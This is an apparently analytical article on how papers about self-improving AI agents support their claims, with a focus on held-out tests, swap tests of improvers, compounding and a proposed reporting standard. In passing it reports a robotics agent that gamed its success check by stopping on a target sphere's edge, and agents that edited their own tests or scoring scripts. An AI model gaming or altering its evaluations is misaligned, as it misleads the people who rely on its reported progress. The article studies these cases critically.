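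Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call ProofAutoGrader a "representative" baseline but don't claim it was the best grader available. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the run improved a strong published grader. To support the claim that the improved grader beat the best available one, the experiment would need to compare it with other graders on the same benchmark, including a simple prompt on the strongest model available at the time.

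### Live-SWE-agent's record

Live-SWE-agent makes the broadest version of this claim. Xia and colleagues report a score of 77.4% on SWE-bench Verified with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, "outperforming all existing software agents, including the best proprietary solution". The system starts each task as mini-SWE-agent, and after every step it prompts the model to consider whether writing a new tool would help. The model may then write a script, such as one that searches the code and shows the surrounding lines. The system discards these tools when the task ends, so unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps no archive of agents and runs no long search on benchmark scores.

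Xia and colleagues compared it with mini-SWE-agent on four models, which makes the contribution of the added prompts easy to see.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Lead in tasks | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 16 | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 17 | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | 24 | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 16 | $0.46 → $0.48 |

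Every comparison shows a lead over mini-SWE-agent, and the extra cost is small. This is good evidence of a gain over mini-SWE-agent, but not over the best scaffold for each model, because mini-SWE-agent is deliberately plain.

For the state-of-the-art claim, Xia and colleagues instead compared the 77.4% with the best scores on the leaderboard, including those of commercial agents, but counted only systems that make a single attempt at each task. Live-SWE-agent ranked first among these in November 2025. The abstract mentions that the agent made no extra attempts but doesn't say that the rivals were also limited to one, so a reader could think the claim covers multi-attempt systems too. The rivals also used different models. Mini-SWE-agent scored 74.2% with Gemini 3 Pro, so a plain loop with the new model could reach most of the 77.4%.

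The comparison on SWE-bench Pro is better matched. The leader of the public leaderboard at the time was SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, at 43.6%. Live-SWE-agent scored 45.8% with the same model, so only the scaffold changed. The lead is about 16 of 731 tasks, which would be statistically significant only if the two agents' results differed on 66 tasks or fewer. Xia and colleagues took SWE-agent's score from the leaderboard, without a cost figure, so they couldn't match the budgets.

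The benefit of writing tools also depends on the model. On a random set of 50 tasks, writing tools raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 62% to 76% but lowered the much smaller GPT-5-nano's from 44% to 14%. The small model often failed to understand the purpose of the tools and got stuck in loops. A claim that Live-SWE-agent is the best scaffold would therefore need to be limited to specific models.

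Comparisons with the best available agent depend on the date as much as on the model. Live-SWE-agent's 77.4% was a record in November 2025, but by September 2026 Vals AI listed 97.0% for plain mini-SWE-agent on a newer model.

### Meta-Harness and the word "reported"

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of claim. Its improver is a coding agent that searches over scaffold code and can read the source code, scores and execution logs of every earlier candidate. The coding experiments used TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents.

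With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the discovered scaffold scored 37.6%. Lee and colleagues compared it with five scaffolds written by people:

| Scaffold written by people, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Points behind Meta-Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 2.1 | 35.5% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 3.9 | 33.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 7.8 | 29.8% |
| Terminus-2 | 9.3 | 28.3% |
| Claude Code | 10.1 | 27.5% |

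The lead over Goose is about two of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, came last with an Anthropic model. A closed product from the model's developer is therefore not always the strongest agent to compare against, and researchers need to run both closed and open agents before deciding which is best.

The preprint abstract of *Meta-Harness* says that its discovered coding scaffolds "surpass the best hand-engineered baselines". The abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, makes the narrower claim that the scaffold beats Terminus-KIRA on Claude Opus 4.6 and ranks first among "reported" agents on Claude Haiku 4.5. The ICML wording is better because it specifies which agents the scaffold was compared with on each model, though it leaves open whether an agent other than Terminus-KIRA did better than the scaffold on Opus 4.6.

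The ranking includes only reported scores, and developers tend to publish scores for their agents on the most capable models. A strong scaffold that nobody has run on Haiku 4.5 is missing from the comparison, so first place among the Haiku 4.5 results may mean less than it seems. Lee and colleagues could test this by running the leading scaffolds from the Opus 4.6 results on Haiku 4.5, wherever the code is available.

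The search may also have started from a strong agent. In a copy of the project's instructions on OpenSkillIndex, the improver's task is to evolve a file named `baseline_kira.py` for Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that Terminus-KIRA was the seed. If so, beating Terminus-KIRA on Opus 4.6 would be a gain over a strong seed. But on Haiku 4.5, Goose scored 1.8 points higher than Terminus-KIRA, so a strong seed for one model may not be the best available agent for another. Researchers who start from the best agent and then test on a second model need to identify the best agent for that model too.

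## Sustained and compounding improvement

Papers use "sustained", "continual" and "compounding" improvement to describe three different things: a best-so-far score that rises during the run, held-out performance that rises over the rounds, and an improver that gets better at improving. Each needs its own evidence, because the best-so-far score can rise when nothing has improved, and held-out performance can rise even if the improver never changes.

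### A line that cannot fall

When a run produces a worse agent, it keeps the old one, so its best-so-far score can only rise or stay level. The top row shows development scores for the seed and five later agents in an invented run, and the held-out rows show two possible sets of held-out scores for that run.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agent's development score | 40 | 45 | 37 | 42 | 48 | 41 |
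| Best development score so far | 40 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 48 | 48 |
| Held-out score of the best agent, case X | 40 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Held-out score of the best agent, case Y | 40 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 46 | 46 |

If a paper plots only the second row, its chart will look the same in both cases, even though the gains accumulate in case Y, while in case X the run had two lucky scores and the agent is no better than its seed.

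To show that gains accumulate, researchers need to score the retained agent on a fixed held-out set at rounds they chose in advance, and report its development scores for the same rounds. Chen and colleagues found 45 studies that call their own system recursive self-improvement and claim accumulating gains. Of these, 27 tested the system at several rounds or checkpoints, and only 7 gave paired development and held-out scores.

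The paired scores can differ considerably. In ECG-RSI, a system from the census, the error rate on the data that guided the loop fell from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds. The average gain on seven outside benchmarks was 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when three of the seven got worse. The gains accumulated, but the third round added almost nothing. DataFoundry, also in the census, performed best after two rounds, and a third round lowered its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3.

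A count of accepted changes is even weaker evidence of sustained improvement. One robotics loop accepted only changes that passed several tests, including a held-out task. It kept accepting changes for 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the target task. The evaluator counted a reach as successful if the arm came within a sphere around the target, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

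### Seven accepted rewrites in AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues report that the main AIDE² run accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and that the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. The paper describes all three runs as sustained improvement.

Chance alone could produce seven acceptances. If no proposal is better than the seed and only chance separates the grades, the *n*th agent graded has a 1 in *n* chance of getting the highest grade so far. Chen and colleagues calculate that such a loop would accept 4.2 of 99 proposals on average. It would accept seven or more about one time in nine. The three runs together accepted 13 rewrites. If the two further runs were as long as the first, three such loops would accept 12.6 on average.

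The counts therefore don't show whether AIDE² differs from a loop that does nothing. A loop whose first proposal is so good that nothing later beats it accepts only one change, and a loop that makes many harmful proposals along with a few good ones may accept very few. The figure of 4.2 also assumes that every proposal received a grade, but some AIDE² proposals crashed.

The timing of the acceptances is more informative. Chance records become rarer as a run goes on, because each new agent has to beat a longer list. Over the first 24 proposals, chance predicts 2.8 acceptances and the run had 2. Over the remaining 75, chance predicts 1.4 and the run had 5. A loop that made no real improvements would get 5 or more in about one of every 80 runs. The dividing line was chosen after seeing the steps, which makes the result look stronger than it is, but the late acceptances are some evidence of a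 real trend.

Even a real rise in the grade may not mean a better research agent. The scoring script for one task failed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But a repaired script can raise a grade without improving research ability, and even careful use of the development grades would not reveal this. The final agent also has a rule for avoiding solutions with a lucky high score, but when the researchers replayed the held-out runs, they found that the rule had never changed which solution the agent picked.

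Held-out tasks can settle whether the agent improved, because neither the luck nor the quirks of the selection tasks carry over to them. The final agent beat its seed on all four held-out benchmarks, so the run did improve it. The team also tested the agent from step 47 on the same benchmarks, which shows roughly when the gains arrived. Its scores were already above the seed's on all four. The run then accepted two more rewrites, but only ALE-Bench showed a clear further gain, from 1713 to 1790, or nearly three standard errors. FML-Bench barely changed, and MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 fell by amounts small enough to be chance. The held-out gains accumulated and then mostly levelled off while the development grade was still rising.

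Those tests cover only agents from the first run. It is still unknown whether the other two runs produced agents that are better on new tasks, or how reliable the method is.

None of this concerns the improver, because AIDE_human proposed every one of the 99 rewrites and never changed.

### Why one run cannot show a better improver

If the improver changes during a run and later rounds bring larger gains than early ones, this alone doesn't show that the improver got better. The agent has also changed, and the new agent may be easier to improve.

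Chen and colleagues show this with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B. If a run applies its early improver to A and its later improver to B, the gain rises from 0.1 to 0.8 regardless of which improvers it uses.

| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Early improver | 0.1 (the run shows this) | 0.8 (the run never tries this) |
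| Later improver | 0.1 (the run never tries this) | 0.8 (the run shows this) |

The gain rose by 0.7 even though the two improvers are equally good. Suppose the two cells that the run never tries had different values, so that the early improver gained 0.1 from either agent and the later one gained 0.8 from either. The later improver would then be far better, but the run's record would be the same.

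Two agents with the same score can differ in how easy they are to improve. One may score zero because it can't do the task, and the other because it does the task well but prints the answer in the wrong format. A one-line edit would fix the second agent, so matching agents by score doesn't control for this difference.

More runs can't separate the effect of the improver from the effect of the agent's state if that state determines which improver the agent gets, because every run then covers the same combinations of the two. Systems that change their improver only through their own accepted edits come close to this. An improver can also get better while the gains shrink, because the agent is approaching the highest score that the benchmark or the model allows, so a flattening curve is not evidence that the improver has stopped getting better.

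### The swap test

Filling the missing cells requires an experiment that pairs an improver with an agent it did not work on during the run. The simplest is the swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver each work on the same starting agent.

1. *Save the improvers.* Researchers keep the original improver and the one from a round they named in advance. If they pick the round with the best results afterwards, they pick some luck along with it.
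2. *Copy one starting agent.* Both improvers get identical code, memory and notes. Anything the later improver brings along from its own run, such as a half-finished solution, gives it a different start.
3. *Give both the same budget.* Equal numbers of proposals are not enough, because a later improver may spend more tokens on each one. Each improver stays fixed during the test, so that the result belongs to it and not to some successor.
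4. *Repeat each arm several times.* Two searches with the same improver can end in quite different places.
5. *Score the resulting agents on held-out tasks.* The development score picks the agent that each search returns and plays no further part.
6. *Subtract.* The result is *G(I₁) − G(I₀)*, the later improver's gain minus the earlier one's, with its uncertainty.

In a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the agent improves itself, the later agent edits a copy of the seed agent instead of its own code for this test. The result applies only to that starting agent. An improver that is good at repairing bare agents may not improve a polished one much, so a general claim requires tests on several starting agents.

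In a frozen-improver control, researchers repeat the run with the improver kept at its original version. Comparing the two runs measures the effect of letting the improver change over the whole run, which may be what a developer wants to know. It doesn't show that the later improver is better than the earlier one, because the two improvers work on different agents after the first accepted change.

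A fixed-improver control and a swap test can give different results. In a hypothetical case, two improvers each know three useful edits worth one point apiece, and their lists don't overlap. A run that keeps the first improver gains 3 points, while a run that switches to the second halfway through gains 6, a difference of 3 points. In a swap test, each improver gains 3 points from the seed, so the difference is zero. The run that switched gained more because the two improvers knew different edits, not because the second was more skilled.

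Researchers seldom run the swap test. Of the 26 studies in the census that claim a better improver, 7 compared a changing improver with a frozen one, and only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starts at a matched budget.

### What the swap tests found

STOP, which applies a program-improving program to its own code, is one of the four. It tested its improvers on the same held-out tasks and initial solutions. According to Chen and colleagues, the self-improved version did better than the seed version with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or the open model Mixtral. The weaker models may have failed to find a better improver, or they may have found one they couldn't use. Either way, a claim that the improver got better applies to the scaffold and model together.

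MetaRSI, a 2026 system, gives the cleanest positive result. The original improver worked on one copy of a released system and an updated improver worked on another, with equal budgets and sealed test data. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, nearly 50% more. This supports the claim that the updated improver is better, but not that improvement compounds.

The later improver also did better in the other two of the four, Sivia and MASS. The MASS result warrants some caution because one model acted as agent, evaluator and optimizer, and scores rose under model judges but stayed flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

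#### AIDE² as its own improver

Srikanth and colleagues also ran a swap test, which they call the ignition test. A discovered agent should take over the outer loop only if it runs the loop better than the agent that discovered it. It might do so because both loops edit code to raise a number, and the selection tasks included work on agent scaffolds, which is close to the outer loop's job.

Both arms started with the agent from step 47 of the main run. In one arm that agent was also the improver, and in the other the improver was AIDE_human. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent as improver and 0.782 with AIDE_human.

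The paper rightly calls the result inconclusive, and the design could hardly have produced a conclusive one. With three runs in each arm, the clearest possible outcome is that every run in one arm beats every run in the other. If the improvers were equally good, a split like that, in either direction, would still happen by chance one time in ten.

The endpoints are also best-so-far scores on the selection tasks, so they cannot fall and do not measure performance on held-out tasks. Both averages finished within 0.005 of the 0.778 that the main run had reached. Such an advanced starting point may have left little to gain on those tasks, and a test that begins from the original seed would give a better improver more room to improve the score.

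The discovered agent's arm reached its final range after roughly 20 steps, while the AIDE_human arm took about 40. If that difference held up, the discovered agent would need half as many proposals to do the same work. It might also have won a test with a budget of 20 steps, which is a good reason to fix the budget in advance. Srikanth and colleagues claim only that the discovered agent was not obviously worse at the job, and they say that a firmer answer, with more runs and held-out tests of every final agent, would cost too much.

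#### The Hyperagents transfer

Zhang and colleagues report the largest effect in *Hyperagents*. Their system puts a task agent and an improver in one editable program. They took programs from earlier runs on two tasks, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and writing reward functions for a simulated robot, and had them build a grader for olympiad mathematics. They kept the improver fixed for 50 iterations and measured the gain in test accuracy from the starting task agent to the best new one. Over five runs, the median gain was zero for the initial program and 63.0 points for the transferred programs.

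Chen and colleagues do not count this as a swap test because the task agent was transferred along with the improver. Both task agents scored zero on mathematics grading, but the transferred one could still have been easier to improve, as in the two-state example. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* addresses this objection by transferring each part separately, which fills in all four cells.

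| Median gain in points (95% interval) | Initial improver | Transferred improver |
|---|---|---|
| Initial task agent | 0.0 (0.0–13.0) | 62.0 (55.0–66.0) |
| Transferred task agent | 10.0 (0.0–56.0) | 63.0 (54.0–63.0) |

The top row is a swap test that changes the improver but keeps the same starting agent. Nearly all of the gain depends on the improver, so the objection no longer explains the result. The interval in the bottom left cell is very wide, which suggests that the transferred task agent helped a lot in some runs.

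It is less certain what the transferred improver had learned. Zhang and colleagues credit general skills, such as keeping a record of which versions scored well and storing notes for later rounds. But the initial task agent scored zero on both mathematics grading and paper review because of the format of its answers. In both tasks, the agent has to read a long text and return one label from a short list. The transferred improver came from runs that had already overcome this formatting problem, so part of the 62 points may come from experience with it. Repeating the comparison with a starting agent that already produces valid grades would separate the two explanations. The arms also had equal numbers of iterations, but their spending may have differed.

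The skill did not transfer from every system. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine, after adapting its fixed instructions by hand for the two earlier tasks, and the median gain was zero.

The paper also reports runs in which the improvers kept changing for 200 iterations, four times as many as before. Runs from the transferred programs reached a median accuracy of 64.0%, not significantly above the 61.0% from the initial program. The initial program nearly caught up, so the transferred improver seems to have provided more of a head start than a higher final accuracy. The paper presents this result under the heading of compounding, but it states that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Those results don't establish compounding either, because the paper compares only two improvers.

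### Benchmark scores as a stand-in for improver skill

Swap tests take a lot of compute, so a search that must choose among dozens of agents can't run one for each. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that coding scores track the ability to self-modify. There is good reason to assume this, because rewriting an agent is a coding task. But fixing a bug from a written description doesn't require the agent to work out what is wrong with itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a procedure written by people handles that diagnosis, and the agents can't edit it during the run. The assumption is weak outside coding because, as Zhang and colleagues remark, there is no reason to expect an agent that becomes better at poetry to become better at editing its own code.

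Wang and colleagues tested the assumption when they built the Huxley-Gödel Machine. For each agent in a finished search, they took the best score among its descendants, excluding the agent itself, and treated that as its true potential for self-improvement. They then measured how well this potential correlates with the number each method uses to pick the next parent.

| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
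|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine: the agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA: the agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine: pooled results of the agent and its descendants | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more influence to predictions that rest on more evaluations. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent's own score is a weak guide to its potential and that their measure is much better. This conclusion is plausible as practical advice for running a search, but it is much weaker as evidence about whether coding skill and self-improvement skill go together.

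The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA rows use the same guide, the agent's own score, but their correlations on the same 60 tasks are 0.285 and 0.444. They differ because each method's correlation comes from the agents it produced. If one guide's correlation can vary that much between searches, the gap between guides is hard to interpret, especially in the unweighted SWE-bench column, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine leads SICA by only 0.07. The paper gives no intervals for any of these figures. The agents in a search also aren't independent, since a parent, a grandparent and a great-grandparent may all get their "potential" from one successful descendant.

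The Huxley-Gödel Machine's guide also has an advantage in this test. It predicts the success of descendants from the results of other descendants. Wang and colleagues removed the branch that contains the best descendant, so the prediction isn't circular. But the comparison uses the completed search, which gives the guide results that weren't available when the search chose a parent.

Noise lowers the correlations in the other two rows. A score from 60 tasks typically differs from the agent's true score by about 6 points. If the true scores of the agents in a search vary by about 5 points, the expected correlation would be at most about 0.6, even if coding skill completely determined self-improvement. Some agents were evaluated on far fewer than 60 tasks, which lowers the limit further.

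The best descendant's score is a flawed measure of an agent's potential because it mixes the agent's skill at making improvements with its starting quality and its number of attempts, the same problem that makes a single run uninformative. Descendants inherit the agent's code, so a strong agent has strong descendants even if it is no better than others at making changes. An agent with 20 descendants also has ten times as many chances at a lucky high score as an agent with two.

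The positive correlations are therefore consistent with the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption, and the low ones don't refute it. The assumption could be tested directly by having several agents with clearly different coding scores each edit a copy of the same seed, with the same budget, and checking whether the better coders produce larger gains.

### When improvement compounds

An improver can get better at every round and still be heading for a standstill. Whether it does depends on how strongly each gain in improving skill feeds into the next. In a simple model, let *d* be the first difference, *G(I₁) − G(I₀)*, and let each later difference be *f* times the one before it. The total advantage over the original improver after *n* rounds is

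*d + f·d + f²·d + … + fⁿ⁻¹·d*

With a first difference of 2 points, the feedback factor *f* decides what happens next.

| *f* | Successive differences, in points | Advantage over the original improver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Never reaches 4 points |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Grows by 2 points a round |
| 1.25 | 2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | Grows faster every round |

If *f* is below 1, the advantage levels off at *d/(1 − f)*, however many rounds the run continues. If *f* is exactly 1, the feedback sustains itself without growing. Improvement compounds only if *f* is above 1, and it stops when scores reach the benchmark's maximum. In real runs *f* may change between rounds, so an estimate from the first few can't be relied on for the twentieth.

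One swap test measures *d* but not *f*. For MetaRSI, *d* is 2.3 points. *f* would exceed 1 only if the next improver gained more than 9.5 points from the same start at the same budget. A gain of 8.5 points would be another success for the method, but it would also be evidence against compounding.

Growth is also harder to measure than a single difference between gains. It depends on *G(I₂) − 2G(I₁) + G(I₀)*, which combines the errors in three estimated gains and doubles the middle one. If the runs vary equally, detecting growth takes about four and a half times as many runs as detecting a single difference of the same size. For AIDE², three runs per arm were too few to settle even the simpler question of whether there was a difference.

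A few studies have tested enough improvers to look for growth in skill from one version to the next. STOP measured the improver from each iteration. Chen and colleagues list two others. One gave the improvers from rounds 0 to 4 the same initial task agent, and the other applied the versions from iterations 1 to 3 to the same seed model. Later improvers did better in both, but neither study reports that the budgets matched. If a later improver uses a larger budget for each proposal, the differences between improvers can grow even when skill does not.

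Cost matters even when every improver has the same budget in the test, because developing the improvers also takes money. Srikanth and colleagues motivate their work with the long-standing pattern of diminishing returns on research spending, which they hope self-improvement can reverse. Suppose that *f* is 1.25 but each new improver costs twice as much to develop as the one before. The second difference is then 25% larger than the first, but each dollar of development buys 37.5% less improvement. The improvement compounds by the definition because the differences are growing, even though the returns on research keep falling.

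## Checking a whole paper, from abstract to verdict

A paper on a self-improving agent can make several of the four claims, and its experiments usually support some better than others. Readers can check each claim in six steps.

1. *Copy out each improvement claim.* Take the exact sentences from the abstract, introduction and conclusion, including those without numbers.
2. *Name the baseline it needs.* This is the seed, a reference agent, the strongest available agent, or a series of earlier improvers given the same starting agent. Some sentences need two baselines.
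3. *Find that comparison in the paper.* It may be in an appendix. If it isn't there, the claim is untested, which doesn't make it false.
4. *Check the conditions.* Both sides need the same model, budget and tasks. The tasks should have had no influence on the run or on the choice of which version's score to report.
5. *Check reruns and uncertainty.* Count how many times the researchers ran the whole loop. Scoring one finished agent several times doesn't show whether another run would produce an agent as good.
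6. *Rewrite the claim.* Put the conditions into the sentence and leave out whatever the evidence doesn't support.

### SICA's claims and baselines

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) introduces SICA with one headline result and a table of scores for every iteration, so an outsider can carry out most of these steps.

SICA's best version so far becomes the next improver, and "best" means the highest utility, which combines benchmark score, cost and time:

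*U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 · (1 − time/300 s)*

Costs above $10 count as $10, and times above 300 seconds count as 300 seconds. The system stops any attempt that reaches 300 seconds and halves its utility. Saving $2 per task raises an agent's utility as much as solving another 10% of the tasks, so an agent can become the next improver without solving more tasks.

The abstract reports "performance gains from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE Bench Verified", along with improvements on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and on synthetic benchmarks. These are claims of a gain over the seed. The introduction calls self-programming agents "a sound alternative" to hand-crafted designs, which implies something close to parity. It also says coding gains may help later rounds, "hopefully compounding", but this is a motivation for the design, not a reported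 result. The paper doesn't claim to beat the best available agent.

The table includes the seed's scores, so the first claim has a baseline. The parity claim lacks one because the paper has no outside agent on the SWE-bench tasks. Its only outside comparison is in a separate experiment on mathematics and science questions, where OpenAI's o3-mini, working alone, scored 87% on one set and 79% on the other. SICA, which could delegate to the same model, averaged 76% across the two. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the scaffold interrupted the model's own reasoning.

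### SICA's conditions and uncertainty

The run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) for most of the work and o3-mini for one reasoning sub-agent. Every version had the same time limit and cost ceiling, so neither a better model nor a looser limit explains the gain. Every iteration used the same 50-task subset of SWE-bench.

Those 50 tasks also helped determine which agent became the next improver, so they were development tasks. The word "random" in the abstract could mislead readers. Random selection prevents researchers from choosing easy tasks, but it doesn't prevent the agent from adapting to the tasks over 15 iterations.

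The 53% is also the highest SWE-bench score in the run. It came from the agent from iteration 14, while the final agent scored 51%.

| | Seed | Iteration 14 | Iteration 15 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 17% | 53% | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench, 50 questions | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| File editing (synthetic) | 82% | 94% | 91% |
| Finding a symbol in a codebase (synthetic) | 35% | 34% | 40% |
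| Average cost per task, all benchmarks | $1.91 | $2.20 | $1.70 |
| Average time per task, all benchmarks | 130 s | 117 s | 115 s |

The final agent matches the abstract better than the agent from iteration 14, which produced the headline result. The final agent beat the seed on all four benchmarks at a lower average cost, whereas the iteration 14 agent cost more and did slightly worse at finding symbols. But the 6-point gain on LiveCodeBench amounts to only three questions and could easily be chance.

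The SWE-bench gain is too large to be chance. The final agent gained 34 points, with a standard error of about 9 if the two results are independent. If none of the 15 later agents had been better than the seed, the best of them would still have scored about 26% by luck, far below 51%.

The size of the gain is less certain. The first four agents averaged 17.5% and the last seven averaged 44.6%, so the 27-point difference doesn't depend on one lucky score. Scores from individual iterations are very hard to interpret. The largest early jump, from 22% to 38%, came with a change that simplified some of the agent's own tests to make its code easier to maintain, which shouldn't help it fix bugs in other projects. Iteration 13 then fell to 27%, between scores of 44% and 53%. With one pass-or-fail attempt at each of 50 tasks, every score would be a multiple of 2%, so a score of 17% isn't possible.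 Some attempts must have gone unscored, or some tasks ran more than once, and the paper doesn't explain which.

Robeyns and colleagues report one run of this experiment, which cost about $7,000. They warn that early ideas strongly influenced later ones and that results may therefore vary a lot between runs. When Wang and colleagues ran the method from a different seed and on a different model, it gained 10 points.

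The SICA paper also acknowledges that the five-minute limit probably lowered the seed agent's score and that much of the early gain came from faster, cheaper file editing. The seed agent had sub-agents and a second model that checked for loops, but its only file-editing tool overwrote whole files, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Anthropic's two-tool scaffold had already scored 49% on all 500 tasks with the same Claude model. SICA's 51% on 50 tasks has a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 65%, so its true score could be well below or well above Anthropic's. The time limit also put SICA at a disadvantage, while its o3-mini sub-agent may have helped it.

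### The verdict on SICA

| Claim | Evidence in the paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the seed | Seed and later agents on the same 50 tasks, with the same models and limits | Supported for one run on its development tasks, but untested on held-out tasks |
| Parity with engineers | No reference agent on SWE-bench | Untested |
| Superiority | No rival agents on SWE-bench | Untested, and not claimed |
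| Compounding | One run with a changing improver and no swap test | Untested, and mentioned only as a hope |

The abstract's sentence could read, "In one 15-iteration run, the agent's score rose from 17% to 51% on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks that also guided the run, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2), an o3-mini sub-agent and a five-minute limit per task."

Chen and colleagues compared 20 well-known self-improvement studies, including SICA. They also found that SICA had no held-out test, no reruns, no budget-matched comparison and no test of the improver. It was the only one of the 20 without any test beyond its development tasks.

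In Athanor, which automates research on model training, 19 of 23 top candidates scored higher on their first evaluation than they averaged on later ones. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent, rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its run, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks. Those benchmarks differ from the development tasks, so overfitting may not explain the whole difference in gains.

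### How the field does

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173, of which 114 qualified for their census because the researchers ran and evaluated an improvement loop of their own. In 90 of these, the researchers describe their own system as recursive self-improvement.

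Of those 90 studies, 90% tested the final system on something beyond the development tasks, but only 60% used tasks that had played no part in any selection. Of the other studies with some outside test, 14 also used the test tasks to make choices, 5 held out tasks for only part of the headline result, and 8 didn't explain how the development and test tasks related. 37% of the 90 compared the loop with another way of spending the same budget, and 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results beyond the development tasks. Six studies had that kind of rerun, a matched-budget comparison and tests at several rounds. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 4 ran a swap test at a matched budget.

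These percentages may be too generous. An AI assistant first coded the papers, and a human then independently coded a random sample of 30. A third reader settled their disagreements, siding with the human in 174 of 177. The assistant's codes matched the settled ones in 81% of 900 cases. Among the 22 sampled studies that call their own system recursive self-improvement, 45% tested on tasks not used for selection and 14% tested reruns of the loop.

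With so few studies, the 45% has a 95% interval of about 27% to 65%, which includes the census figure of 60%. The finding about reruns is more secure because the assistant and the human agreed on it for 97% of the sample. They agreed for only 67% on whether the test tasks were free of selection. Many papers are vague about this, so readers following step 4 can expect similar trouble.

Most codes outside the sample were not checked individually by a person. Chen and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the disagreements and recoded the affected items, but they still think the census too often counts studies as having clean tests.

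The sample of 114 studies also depends on a phrase search. It includes STOP and AIDE² but not SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine or Hyperagents. Those three are in the comparison set of 20 well-known works taken from another survey. In that set, 45% tested on tasks not used for selection, 20% had a matched-budget comparison and 25% tested reruns. Similar gaps therefore exist outside the phrase search, although a hand-picked set can't show how common they are across the field.

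The census records only what papers report, and researchers may have run controls they left out. The literature is also very young, with 153 of the 173 papers posted in 2026. Studies posted since 1 September did better on clean tests than earlier ones, 66% against 46%, but the difference could be due to chance.

### The proposed reporting standard

Chen and colleagues propose a standard in which the evidence required depends on the claim. A study that claims only that its final agent is better needs to follow only the standard's first two rows.

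| Claim | Always report | Report where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim | The claim and its scope; the scores that guided the run and the separate test scores; how the authors chose the reported version; the number of candidates and runs; the cost | Changes to the grader; repairs made by people |
| Better final agent | Seed and final agent on tasks unused for selection; how the test's grader relates to the run's grader | A matched-budget alternative if the paper credits the loop; a null control if the run scored many candidates |
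| Gains that accumulate | Held-out scores at rounds chosen in advance, with development scores for the same rounds | The number of rounds the claim covers |
| A repeatable loop | At least two full runs from the same start, their spread, and the quantity they estimate | If reruns cost too much, a claim limited to one run |
| A better improver | A swap test at a matched budget, with its uncertainty | A frozen-improver control as supporting evidence; an inconclusive result, reported as such |
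| Compounding | Repeated swap tests over a stated number of rounds; the quantity that grows; the total cost | |

A null control repeats the loop with feedback that carries no information, such as shuffled scores, or with edits that can't help. Any gain in this control comes from selection alone. If a model grades the final test, researchers should check its grades against a more reliable reference, such as expert labels. The check should use answers produced after the run, because the agent may have learned to write answers that the model wrongly accepts.

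The standard also separates three costs that papers often mix up. The cost of running the finished agent matters when comparing agents, and the cost of the search matters when comparing loops. The total cost, including failed candidates and human work, matters when deciding whether a run is worthwhile. Researchers should say which cost they matched.

The standard, like the five claims it is built on, doesn't require a comparison with an agent built by engineers. Researchers who claim to match or beat such an agent should therefore add a row for the reference agent or the strongest rivals.

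### What each comparison costs

Anyone planning a study can use SICA's costs as a rough guide. Its run cost $7,000, and each attempt at a task cost about $2 on average across its benchmarks, though SWE-bench tasks may cost more.

| Comparison | What to run | Approximate cost | Claim it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Seed and final agent on 100 tasks | $400 | Gain over the seed, for this agent |
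| Held-out checkpoints | Three intermediate agents on the same 100 tasks | $600 more | Gains that accumulate during the run |
| Reference agent | Final agent and one engineered agent on 630 tasks | $2,500 | Parity within 5 points |
| Strongest rivals | Final agent and three rivals on 1,740 tasks | $14,000 | Superiority, for a lead of 3 points |
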